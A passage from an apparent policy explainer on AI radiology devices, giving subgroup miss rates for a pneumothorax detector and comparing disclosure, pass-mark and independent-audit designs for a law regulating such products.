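| Large pneumothorax | 18 of 350 | 5.1% (3.3 to 8.0) | – |

The largest gap between the sexes or age groups is a miss rate 7.9 percentage points higher in women than in men (95% interval 2.3 to 13.9). Women more often had a small pneumothorax, and if their pneumothoraces had the same mix of sizes as men's, the gap would be 4.6 points.

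*Note on the intervals:* they ignore similarities between patients at the same hospital, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater.

In ten minutes, a purchasing committee could learn from this page that the product is noticeably worse for women and that pneumothorax size explains less than half of the difference. A hospital that mostly uses portable machines should expect a higher miss rate than the overall figure. The result for Asian patients is close to the average, but with only 28 cases the true miss rate could be twice as high. The committee should also ask the manufacturer why it chose a backbone whose supplier will not disclose how many women were in the data.

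### Three ways to design the law

Legislators could require manufacturers to publish results for each patient subgroup and let buyers judge whether those results are acceptable. They could also set a minimum standard, or require someone other than the manufacturer to do the testing.

| Design | Who produces the figures | What happens if the gap is large | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure alone | Manufacturer | Buyers decide | Buyers may not read or understand the report |
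| Disclosure with a pass mark | Manufacturer | The product cannot be sold for that use | Encourages manufacturers to aim for the mark and stop there |
| Independent audit | Outside laboratory | Depends on whether the law also sets a pass mark | Cost, and too few auditors |

Disclosure alone is cheap and quick to introduce, and it would greatly improve on what manufacturers publish now, but it works only if someone acts on the results. A large hospital can refuse to buy the specimen product or bargain for a better version, while a patient who arrives by ambulance can do neither. Disclosure also does not stop a manufacturer from making the figures look better than they are.

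A pass mark protects patients whose hospital never reads the report, but it is hard to set well. Suppose the law required manufacturers to show that the product misses at most 25% of cases in every patient group. The specimen product would meet this for women, whose interval ends at 23.3%, but not for Black patients, whose interval ends at 25.7%, even though its measured miss rate is lower for them. The manufacturer tested too few Black patients. With twice as many and the same miss rate, the interval would end at about 23% and the product would pass. The rule would therefore give manufacturers a useful incentive to recruit more patients from large minorities. For very small groups, however, it would keep nearly every product off the market, so the law would need an exception, perhaps with a deadline for collecting the missing cases.

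Independent audits address the problem of trust, and a recent Medicare pilot outside radiology shows what an outside check can uncover. In the pilot, which is running in six states, AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests and that the figure rose to 84% after human review, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. In the first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six companies involved. The public learned of this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. Audits would therefore need to come with a duty to publish the results.

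An auditor that manufacturers choose and pay has a reason to keep them happy, so it would be better if the regulator assigned the auditor and collected the fee. A laboratory's test images also become less useful if a manufacturer can keep submitting versions until one scores well, so the laboratory would need to limit the number of attempts and replace the images regularly. It would also have as much trouble as anyone else finding patients from small groups.

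Capacity for independent audits is also short. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* counts 1,059 radiology devices among those the FDA has cleared. A laboratory that tested two a week would need about ten years to test them all, and many would have changed by then. Audits would have to begin with the products that could do the most harm, such as those that look for emergencies or act without a clinician's review.
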